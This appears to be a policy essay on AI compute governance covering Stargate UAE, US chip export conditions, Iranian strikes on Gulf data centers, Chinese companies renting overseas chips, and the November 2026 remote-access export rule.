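President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the campus on May 15, 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

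Land is the smallest attraction of building in Abu Dhabi. The campus covers ten square miles, or about 6,400 acres, only slightly more than Fermi leased for Project Matador in Texas. Permits probably matter more. Project Jupiter had to satisfy several state and federal bodies, whereas in Abu Dhabi the man who controls the builder is also one of the most senior people in the government. Approvals should come quickly as long as he wants the project, but a developer that fell out with him would have little recourse.

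Even free electricity would save a developer little, because power is a small part of a data center's cost. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, counts cheap energy among the Gulf's three lasting advantages, along with capital and geography, but a government's ability to promise several gigawatts at once matters more. Supplying that much will be hard even for the UAE, since the full campus could use as much power as a quarter of the country's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

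State money may be the most valuable thing the Gulf offers. Soliman puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing at $30 billion to $50 billion and says that no other class of investor is paying for projects of that size. In many Gulf agreements, the host government provides the capital, so the American company risks much less. At Stargate UAE, G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Oracle in Texas, so Gulf money is one more source of funding for OpenAI, but it could be decisive for a developer without such partners.

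A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the US East Coast. The shorter delay makes a chatbot feel quicker in Mumbai but doesn't affect training. Some companies would therefore build in the Gulf to serve nearby users even if power and permits were easy to get at home.

### Waiting for the first 200 megawatts

OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE*, published a week after the unveiling, that it expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. In December 2025, the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund that backs G42, promised them for the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were working on the site at the time, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*.

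By June 2026 the target had slipped to the end of the year, as TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported. In late October G42 still expected to open the first phase in 2026 but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises 500 megawatts in 2026, but G42 and OpenAI have said 200.

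The first phase does not appear to have opened by early December. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, lists no working capacity and estimates that the first two buildings would start up around December 1. That date is partly a guess, because Epoch based it on a comparison between the two partly finished buildings in its latest satellite image, from November 2025, and another UAE data center that was running more than a year late.

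Epoch expects the first 200 megawatts to provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips. It estimates that the full gigawatt will provide the equivalent of about 2 million in January 2028, at a cost of $37.9 billion. G42's schedule, from October 2025, allowed three years for the full gigawatt, which would mean late 2028.

Building in Abu Dhabi isn't clearly faster than building in Texas. If the first buildings open in December, that will be about 19 months after the announcement, while Vantage promised its first building at Shackelford in about 16. Epoch expects Abu Dhabi to reach 1 gigawatt after 32 months and Shackelford to reach 1.4 gigawatts after a little over three years, so the two should grow at about the same pace. Abu Dhabi looks better beside a weaker American site, such as the federal campus at Paducah, which won't be complete until 2031 or 2032. That comparison is more relevant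 for a developer that has already filled its best sites at home.

### The Microsoft and G42 agreement

Washington had been negotiating with G42 well before OpenAI arrived. In April 2024 Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft (2024) said the deal rested on a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, which drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments.

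Microsoft said in November 2025 that the agreement requires both companies to meet or exceed US standards for cybersecurity, physical security and export controls. They must also check who their customers are, protect data and follow standards for "responsible AI". Microsoft consulted members of both parties in Congress and changed the agreement in response.

Much of the bargain concerned China, though the evidence for those terms comes from news reports. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft invests $1.5B in UAE-based AI company G42* (2024) cites the Financial Times for G42's promise to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese technology company. It cites Bloomberg for an earlier understanding with the Commerce Department that G42 would scale back in China. According to Lim's *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (2024), the White House liked the investment because it pushed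 Huawei out.

Microsoft was one of the few companies to win licenses to ship chips to the UAE under Biden, and it gives much of the credit to its work on meeting the security conditions. Those licenses let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400, under updated safeguards.

The government let the company have chips on the condition that it accept security duties. This arrangement worked under two administrations that agreed on little else about AI, while Biden's federal leases never got that far. The duties were mostly meant to keep chips and data away from the wrong people, though some of that security would also protect model weights stored at the site. "Responsible AI" could in principle include testing models for dangerous abilities, but Microsoft doesn't mention any such tests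 in its description.

### Conditions on the chips for Stargate UAE

The May 2025 agreement did not itself release any chips. Later that year the Commerce Department issued the first licenses, for several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. The UAE's investments in the United States had to be settled first, and a week earlier Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had complained about how long that was taking.

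On November 19 the US Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but does not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to plan for.

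| Term | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or the equivalent, for G42 | Published | US Department of Commerce |
| Security and reporting duties for G42 | Their existence, but not their content | US Department of Commerce |
| Computing only for large US cloud companies and approved providers, with checks on customers | Published in outline | US Department of Commerce |
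| Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the US | Published, without an amount | OpenAI |
| Chip deliveries timed to match that investment | Press reports only | Middle East AI News |
| Up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE | Press reports only | Middle East AI News |
| An end to the UAE's AI ties with China | Press reports only | The Straits Times |

The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, so the reported quota would fill about one gigawatt a year across the whole country. G42's 35,000 chips would fill 70 megawatts, about a third of the first phase. Epoch interprets the reported agreements as letting G42 or Oracle acquire 100,000 chips a year. At that rate, Stargate UAE would take about five years to fill its gigawatt, or less with newer chips, which each use more power.

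The process was also slow. In May 2026, a year after the agreement and about six months after G42's authorization, the UAE's ambassador confirmed that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived. There is no sign that finished buildings stood empty during the wait, but if construction had been faster, the same wait would have been very expensive.

G42 has gone further than its published terms require. According to the UAE Embassy, the company is testing a system that uses cryptography to track every workload on its American chips and lets US officials check in real time who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, has praised the system and called it voluntary. If it works as described, US officials could see more of what happens on a cluster in Abu Dhabi than on one in Texas. But the system is designed to catch unauthorized users, so it would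 presumably not flag an authorized developer training a dangerous model.

Most of these burdens fell on the host. The UAE gave up Chinese partnerships and put money into American data centers, and G42 must meet the reporting requirements. None of the published terms requires OpenAI to test a model or hold one back. In the inequality *C* ≤ *V* − *O*, the host government bore a large part of *C* for the developer. A developer could therefore get its chips by going abroad and accept few of the burdens itself, if its host wanted the project enough to take them on.

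### License-free chips from July 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries in its export rules. The Emirati government and approved companies can now get advanced chips without a license, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). The approved companies include G42 and US companies operating in the UAE, such as Amazon, Apple and xAI. OpenAI is not among Freifeld's examples, but as a US company it would seem to qualify.

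The department eased the export controls to reward the UAE as an ally, and its reasons had little to do with AI safeguards. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury (the US-Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026), and its trade with and investment in the United States. Besides AI chips, the change covers military equipment, satellites and, according to *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales* (Hawkins, 2026), technology for oil and gas production.

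A developer that builds abroad is supposed to face conditions on chips instead of the conditions a government can attach to power and land at home. Microsoft made roughly that exchange in the UAE, and so did Stargate UAE until July 2026, although the host bore most of the cost. Since then, American companies building there have faced much weaker chip conditions. The Commerce Department no longer has to approve each purchase, though it may still require something of a company before approving it, and G42 may still owe the reports it agreed to in 2025.

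OpenAI gained power, capital and a new market in Abu Dhabi. Building abroad did not free it from any AI commitments in Texas, because its campuses there came with none.

Washington could reverse the July decision. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a November rule mainly about overseas data centers with Chinese customers, lists a downgrade in export status among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat is strongest before a shipment, because once the chips are in Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department can't easily recover them, though it can still withhold the next generation.

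### Iranian strikes on Gulf data centers

In early March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles struck three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The sites went offline, disrupting banking, payments and delivery apps. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud, though nobody has shown that the strikes affected that computing.

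In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE by name and showed a map of its location. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran attacked during the war.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that the Gulf is a poor refuge. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted in September. A data center is easy to disable, because its cooling equipment stands in the open and the computers can't run without it. By then the UAE was reconsidering the whole campus. Four of Reuters' sources expected it to become a network of sites around the country, possibly with some underground. The first phase was to stay where it was, with added protection against air attack. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

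Building a data center underground adds both expense and delay. A bunker developer cited in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) estimates that an underground shelter the size of an average data center would cost about $200 million, before power, cooling and servers. That is small compared with Epoch's estimate of $37.9 billion for Stargate UAE. But he also expects construction to take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary building. Based on Cleanview's revenue figures, delaying a gigawatt of capacity by a year costs at least $10 billion, about fifty times as much as the shelter.

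Soliman thinks the attacks failed to scare investors away, because Gulf governments see AI as a national project and can wait decades for a return. He also argues that defending data centers is "eminently feasible", citing figures that show Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles by May 6, of which 150 hit, and 5,208 drones, of which 253 hit. But that means 403 weapons got through, and a few were enough to knock out three Amazon sites. An interception rate of 95 percent is much less reassuring for a single campus that Iran has put on a map than for a whole country.

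State-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus and took measures to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Brookfield, which is developing the Paducah campus, confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar would go ahead. In October, Humain announced another 84 megawatts of computing in Saudi Arabia, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

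Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) cites a research firm's finding that the war had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers by mid-March and that operators had moved major workloads elsewhere. It also reports that investors are increasingly interested in European data centers as businesses spread their data across more locations.

Both readings can be right, because the parties have different things at stake. If a missile destroys the chips at Stargate UAE, their owner, probably G42, loses the hardware, while OpenAI loses computing time. A developer can accept that risk for work it can move to another site within hours, such as answering users' questions. It would be much less willing to depend on Abu Dhabi for its most important training run. Scattering the campus across the country would also make very large runs harder. The war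 has therefore probably harmed the Gulf more as a place to train frontier models than as a place to run them.

### Could a holdout developer follow OpenAI?

OpenAI developed its agreement "in close coordination" with the US government and thanked Trump for making it possible. A holdout developer that tried to build a similar campus in 2025 would have had to ask the Commerce Department for licenses while refusing what another part of the government wanted. Even without rejecting the application, the department might have driven the developer elsewhere by not answering for a few months.

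In late 2026, an American developer that qualifies for the exemption Freifeld describes no longer needs permission to ship the chips. According to that description, the exemption depends on a company's nationality and approval, with no mention of safety commitments. To stop a qualifying developer, the department would have to decide to withdraw its approval or change the rule, and either step would likely draw lobbying from other companies. Delay, which helped the government under licensing, now helps the developer, because it can keep shipping until the department acts.

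A foreign developer has a harder path, since it would need its own approval or have to become a customer of a company that already had approval. The May 2025 announcement reserved the campus's computing for large US cloud companies and approved providers, so those companies would decide whom to serve, subject to the checks on customers.

The holdout would also need the UAE's consent, over which Washington still has a great deal of influence. The Emirati ambassador has said that his country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, wants more advanced chips every year, and has American troops stationed near its largest AI project. If the US government asked the UAE to turn a developer away, it probably would, rather than risk all of this for one tenant. The war has strengthened Washington's influence by making the Gulf's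 need for air defense more obvious, although it also gave the UAE the standing to win the July exemption.

So the UAE could be a useful outside option for a developer that the US government ignores, but a poor one if the government is actively trying to pressure the developer. It depends on how much political effort the government is willing to make. Officials who wouldn't quarrel with an ally over a missed security audit might do so over a developer's refusal to let anyone test a model that could help build biological weapons.

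### Permissive host countries

A more general worry is that countries will compete for data centers by asking less and less of developers. If one host demands security audits, another can offer the same power without them, and no government can then demand much. Such competition is beginning in the Gulf, where Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity in Saudi Arabia and the UAE is seeking many of the same American customers for its 5-gigawatt campus. G42 is also developing sites in France, Italy and Kazakhstan.

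So far, though, the competition has been over power, money and access to American chips. The UAE got its chips by accepting more supervision than the United States applies to data centers at home. A host that advertised itself as a haven from US demands would risk its chip supply, and without advanced chips its cheap land and power would be worth little to a frontier developer. A permissive host therefore needs either the US government's tolerance or another source of good chips.

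The July exemption shows how Washington can provide that tolerance without intending to. Washington loosened control over chips to reward a military ally, and so gave up a chance to ask developers for something. Other governments that help the United States in a war or invest heavily there could get the same treatment. Each new exemption would give holdout developers another place to build, even if those governments all remained loyal partners.

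Governments can limit the damage by attaching commitments to the developer instead of the site. Biden's order attached them to the site, so a developer could have avoided them by keeping a model in Abu Dhabi. A company's promise to let government scientists test all its frontier models would apply wherever it trained them. OpenAI is an American company with most of its computing in the United States, where a US agency can reach it. Moving some of its chips to the Gulf would do little to weaken such a commitment unless the company also moved its staff and headquarters.

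## Renting computing capacity instead of owning it

A developer can rent chips over a network, without building anything itself, from a company that already has the hardware, building and electricity. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave (a cloud company that specializes in AI chips), and Anthropic from Google and Amazon.

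*Remote access* is the use of chips by someone who neither owns nor holds them. It complicates conditional inputs because governments mostly deal with owners. An export license covers shipping chips to whoever takes delivery, an air permit goes to whoever runs the power plant, and a lease goes to whoever builds on the land.

At Shackelford, for example, one company supplies the power, another puts up the buildings, a third owns the chips, and a fourth, OpenAI, uses them. If the power plant's permit included a duty to protect model weights, that duty would apply to OpenAI only if every contract in between included it too.

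Most of the evidence on how much a condition on owners constrains renters comes from China, whose developers have spent years renting American chips they couldn't buy.

### Why renting was not an export

A Chinese company needs a US license to get advanced American chips, even if a foreign subsidiary buys them. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, confirmed this on May 31, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), the requirement dates from November 2023 and applies wherever the company operates. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, would therefore need a license to buy such chips for a data center in Singapore, but until November 2026 it could generally rent the same chips there without one.

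The difference goes back to an opinion that the bureau issued in January 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the Washington law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau did not consider computing power supplied through the cloud to be covered by its rules. An export happens when goods, software or technology go abroad or reach a foreign person. A cloud customer sends in data and gets results back while the chip stays where it is, so nothing is exported unless the customer downloads controlled software or receives controlled technology.

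That reading was reasonable in 2009, when hardly anyone could rent enough computing for it to matter. By 2026, it oddly let Chinese customers rent any number of Nvidia's Blackwell and H200 chips, even though they could not buy Blackwells at all and licenses reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 of the older H200s (King 2026, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

The owners were therefore not breaking the law by renting computing capacity to Chinese customers, and in May the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the arrangements as neither clandestine nor illicit.

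### Rentals in Malaysia, Japan and Norway

The largest deal with published details is in Malaysia, where Aolani Cloud is to own and operate 36,000 Blackwell chips, worth around $2.5 billion, for ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. It wasn't clear who was paying for the chips. Nvidia had no objections and considered the deal consistent with US export controls.

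In December 2025 Tencent, another Chinese technology company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and that Chinese customers have reserved capacity there for five to seven years at a time.

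ByteDance also rents chips in Europe through its Singapore subsidiary, Spring, which uses more than 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway that belong to Nscale, a British cloud company. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that Spring provided 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025, and that the deal helped Nscale win contracts worth billions of dollars with Anthropic and Microsoft.

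The companies that rent out this capacity are small, and each has one very large customer. If a government asked Aolani or Nscale to impose terms on ByteDance, the company would risk most of its income by complying. It would be very unlikely to agree unless it would otherwise lose its chips.

### How much capacity Chinese companies rent

The most widely used estimate of rented capacity is 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would add about 60 percent to China's computing capacity in 2026. King reached it by adding up the rentals that journalists and companies reported. She offers it as a lower bound, but thinks the true number is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

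To set an upper bound on how much computing capacity Chinese companies rent, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million, and then the capacity that American frontier developers were using, which left 11 million. She then adjusted for chips with less certain owners, which brought the total to about 9 million. Chinese companies could be renting that much only if they had taken all the remaining rentable capacity in the world, so the upper bound is of little use for estimating what they actually rent.

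The lower bound isn't a firm minimum either, because reported deals may include chips that haven't arrived yet. The deals in Malaysia, Japan and Norway involve about 53,000 Blackwell chips. Each is somewhat more than twice as powerful as an H100, so together they equal perhaps 130,000 H100s, a fifth of King's figure. The rest of the figure depends on other reports of varying quality. Cloud companies may know the real number, but King is not aware of any that share it with the US government.

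The estimate that rentals add 60 percent to China's computing capacity is weaker than the estimate that they total 670,000 H100-equivalents, because it also depends on how much capacity China has of its own. It implies that China has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is close to what Epoch AI's figures imply for chips that China made itself or bought legally by the end of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in another 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. Counting those chips, the same rentals add far less than 60 percent.

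*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates the total number of AI chips available to China in two independent ways. One estimate counts chips from every source, and the other works backward from the computing power needed to train and run China's models. The results are nearly the same, about 2.8 million chips. Corvino allows that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. It also isn't clear whether the total already includes rented chips.

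| China's capacity without the rentals | H100-equivalents | What 670,000 would add |
|---|---|---|
| Base implied by King's 60 percent | 1.1 million | 60% |
| Base implied by Epoch AI, with smuggled chips | 2 million | 34% |
| ChinaTalk's total, if it includes the rentals | 2.1 million | 31% |
| ChinaTalk's total, if it leaves them out | 2.8 million | 24% |

A quarter to a third seems more plausible than 60 percent for all the computing capacity China can use, though 60 percent may be about right for what it can use legally. Smuggling may also be more extensive than Epoch thinks. In the SemiAnalysis article *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is probably over a million H100-equivalents, which would lower the percentage further.

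King estimates that in 2026 China will own less than 5 percent as much computing capacity as the United States has, so even if renting added 60 percent, China would still have under 8 percent. But renting matters more to a single developer than to the country. ByteDance's Malaysian cluster would hold 36,000 of Nvidia's better chips in one place, which is what a developer needs for a large training run.

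One campus could change the estimate a great deal. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a data center in the Malaysian state of Johor with about 584,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as King's total for all Chinese rentals. Epoch can estimate the campus's power use and cost ($17.9 billion) from satellite images and other records, but it doesn't know who owns or rents the chips.

Before the November rule, forecasters expected the rentals to grow quickly. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post article, reported a forecast of 1 million H100-equivalents for 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

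### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access to controlled goods. The Senate has its own version. Neither bill had become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed the act among other pending legislation.

The House and Senate texts differ in which cloud services they cover. Cloud companies offer bare machines (*infrastructure as a service*), managed systems on which customers train or run their own models (*platform as a service*), and finished programs such as chatbots (*software as a service*). *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds that the Senate text covers only bare machines, while the House text appears to cover all three.

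The Senate's definition is too narrow for its purpose. A Chinese company that the law barred from renting bare machines could train the same model on a managed platform that runs on the same chips. IAPS wants the Senate to add managed platforms to the definition, which seems clearly right.

If the House text covers finished software, the Commerce Department could decide which foreigners may use an American AI model, even when no chips or model weights leave the country. The department has already tried something similar, telling Anthropic by letter that the company needed a license to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals anywhere. Anthropic then shut off access. IAPS doubts that existing law clearly covers the use of a model over the internet. It doesn't oppose including software but wants Congress to limit that power.

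That power would matter well beyond China. A developer that rents all its chips has no export licenses of its own to lose, but it does have foreign customers. If it needed a license to serve them, the government could put conditions on that license regardless of who owned the chips.

### Whom the November 2026 rule covers

On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department, without waiting for Congress, filed a rule that restricts many of these rentals. It took effect three days later as an *interim final rule*, which is binding even while the public comments on it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. The department's announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

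The rule leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place. The Bureau of Industry and Security restricts the chips that cloud providers need, rather than treating cloud service itself as an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that will serve certain customers on a significant scale.

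Those tenants are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is on the embargo list. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese.

The rule measures scale in *total processing performance*, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. A data center exceeds the threshold when it provides covered tenants with more than 12 million points, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million points with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That is low compared with the 25,000 older chips on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which would have scored about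 ten times as much.

Sites that share work over a network count together as "linked data centers". Even if a landlord kept every site separate and just under the threshold, it would need nearly 900 sites to supply 670,000 H100-equivalents, so the threshold leaves room for small customers but not for a frontier developer.

If a data center takes on a covered tenant after the chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a license at that point. Data centers that already served such tenants have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The department will consider each application on its merits, so it may allow some rentals to continue.

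A separate part of the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a license, whoever the tenant is. The department sees a higher risk that chips sent to these five countries will end up somewhere else. Companies with US headquarters are exempt there if the exporter files reports. Norway and Japan are not on the list, but the rule on tenants applies there too.

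An American cloud company can still ship chips to Malaysia without a license, unless it knows that a large Chinese tenant will use them. The license requirement will hurt American cloud companies, which by the Carnegie Endowment's count have invested more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Carnegie expects Chinese customers to use much of the region's new capacity.

### Gaps in the rule

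The rule does not cover *commercial recommender systems*, the software that online shops and social networks use to decide what to show people. The department considers them less of a threat. But recommending videos is ByteDance's main business, and the chips used for this can also train a language model. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know what its customer is running, which is much harder to find out than where the customer is headquartered.

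The rule appears not to cover chips inside the United States. When Nvidia sells chips to a data center in Ohio, nothing leaves the country, and the department describes the new restrictions as applying to overseas data centers. A Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Ohio that it can no longer rent freely in Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap because it covers the rental service, wherever the chips are. This is the best reason for Congress to finish the act even though the rule is in force.

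The rule requires data center operators and exporters to investigate their customers, including indirect owners, but it will be difficult to apply to a campus like the one in Johor, where outsiders can't tell who owns the chips.

Finally, the threat of "future export restrictions" gives a landlord a strong reason to comply if it wants Nvidia's next generation of chips. A landlord content to rent out its old chips until they wear out has less to fear, although the department could also punish it directly or penalize the country that hosts it.

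### How lawyers and the market have received it

Wiley and Morrison Foerster agree that the rule is a large change. Wiley thinks it narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it. Morrison Foerster is more concerned about earlier data centers with Chinese tenants, and finds that the department makes "significant but contestable" claims about their legality. Those claims probably concern chips that a landlord bought specifically to serve a Chinese company, since the department's text describes licenses as already necessary for chips exported "for" such companies. If the department reads the old rules this way, some landlords that thought they were acting lawfully may face penalties. Morrison Foerster also expects disputes over the threshold and over which data centers count as linked.

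Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, expects much closer scrutiny of chip sales to overseas data centers that serve other companies. Less than three weeks after the rule appeared, Nanos and colleagues reported that suppliers and investors were already pulling back from anything to do with China, and they did not expect things to return to how they were.

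Nvidia had begun to tighten its own terms before the rule came out. On November 9, Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia was requiring its overseas cloud partners to have at least 51 percent non-Chinese business. If Nvidia had applied that test to revenue, Nscale would have failed it in 2025, and Aolani probably would have too. Downing also reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips was selling for $2.8 million on the black market, a sign that Chinese demand exceeded supply.

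It is too early to say how much capacity Chinese developers will lose. The deadline for existing landlords is still more than two months away, and the first licensing decisions will show whether the department means to end these rentals or supervise them. But the rule shows that renting was a very good outside option for Chinese developers only as long as Washington allowed it. A landlord can cut off a tenant in an afternoon, whereas a smuggled chip is almost impossible to recover once it is in China.

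### Microsoft's contract with Nebius

Renting is also common inside the United States, mainly because the provider has to find the power. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, $17.4 billion for computing capacity at a new data center in New Jersey until 2031. Over five years, that is about $3.5 billion a year, which would pay for roughly 300 megawatts at Cleanview's estimate of AI data center revenue per megawatt.

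Nebius had planned to generate electricity on site for the computing capacity it was to deliver to Microsoft. After running into trouble over the air permit, it redesigned the plant around fuel cells. Microsoft didn't have to handle this problem itself, as xAI did when it fought over its turbines. Microsoft had a delivery date and, according to Nebius's statements to investors, could cancel if Nebius missed it and couldn't offer other capacity.

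A tenant still loses money when a data center is late. For each month of delay, Nebius loses about $290 million in rent, and Microsoft loses whatever it would have earned with the chips above that rent. On SemiAnalysis's high estimate of $100 billion a year per gigawatt, 300 megawatts would bring in $2.5 billion a month, so Microsoft could easily lose more than Nebius. Microsoft can bear this better than most tenants because it has many other sites. A small developer that had rented all its capacity from one late landlord would be in serious trouble.

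The arrangement also shows how a government's conditions could apply to a company other than the one they were meant for. If New Jersey or a federal agency had offered Nebius a quick grid connection in return for AI safety commitments, Nebius could have promised to guard the building and screen its staff, but not that Microsoft would test a model before release. Microsoft is also a cloud company and might rent the same chips to someone else, in which case even Microsoft could not promise alone that a model would be tested.

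### What a domestic holdout could rent

An American developer that refused the government's commitments would have many possible suppliers. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reports that SemiAnalysis was tracking 209 companies that rent out AI chips in late 2025. Developers with spare chips can also rent them out, so even a rival like SpaceX, with its Colossus data centers, could be a supplier.

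Far fewer companies can rent out a very large cluster. By King's count, American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and she names Google, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave among the main ones. A holdout that wanted 100,000 would need about 1 percent of the roughly 9 million that are open to commercial customers. But the Shackelford campus alone is to have 3.6 million. No company has that much idle capacity, so a developer that wants such a campus has to order it years ahead from one of a handful of companies.

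That makes the largest cloud companies a possible point of control. They want power, land and permits for their own data centers, and a government could offer these on the condition that the companies rent large clusters only to developers that have accepted certain commitments. A developer that refused would then have to rent from smaller providers or build its own data centers.

No US rule discussed here does anything like this. The November rule, the Remote Access Security Act and an earlier proposal from January 2024 all concern foreign customers. The 2024 proposal would have made American cloud companies verify those customers and report some of their large training runs. Under any of the three, an American developer could have rented as much computing capacity as it liked without anyone asking whether it had tested its models or protected its weights.

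Cloud companies can set their own terms and refuse customers they consider dangerous, but they are less likely to refuse one that pays billions of dollars a year. Several of the largest also compete with their customers. If Google refused to rent to a rival that wouldn't sign a safety pledge, the rival would accuse it of using safety to shut out competition, and might well sue. A law requiring all cloud companies to apply the same terms would protect them from that accusation.

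### Conditions on owners and conditions on tenants

Governments and companies have several ways to hold the owners of computing capacity responsible for their tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on licenses for certain chips bound for China, requires the buyer to screen remote users. Biden's order of January 2025 would have gone furthest on safety, because it required a data center's owner or operator to sign an agreement covering every model at the site, including a tenant's.

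| Condition | Who has to meet it | What it covers about the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary air permit | Owner of the power plant | Nothing |
| Lease under Biden's 2025 order | Owner or operator of the data center | Evaluation of any model at the site |
| January 2026 chip rule | Buyer of the chips | Screening of remote users |
| Nvidia's 51 percent quota | Cloud partner | Whether the tenant is Chinese |
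| November 2026 rule | Exporter, owner or operator | Headquarters, amount of computing and, for recommender systems, use |

Apart from those in Biden's lease, these conditions mostly concern who the tenant is, which a landlord can check from company records. A landlord would struggle to check whether a tenant had tested a model properly, and few developers would let a landlord that competes with them look closely enough to find out.

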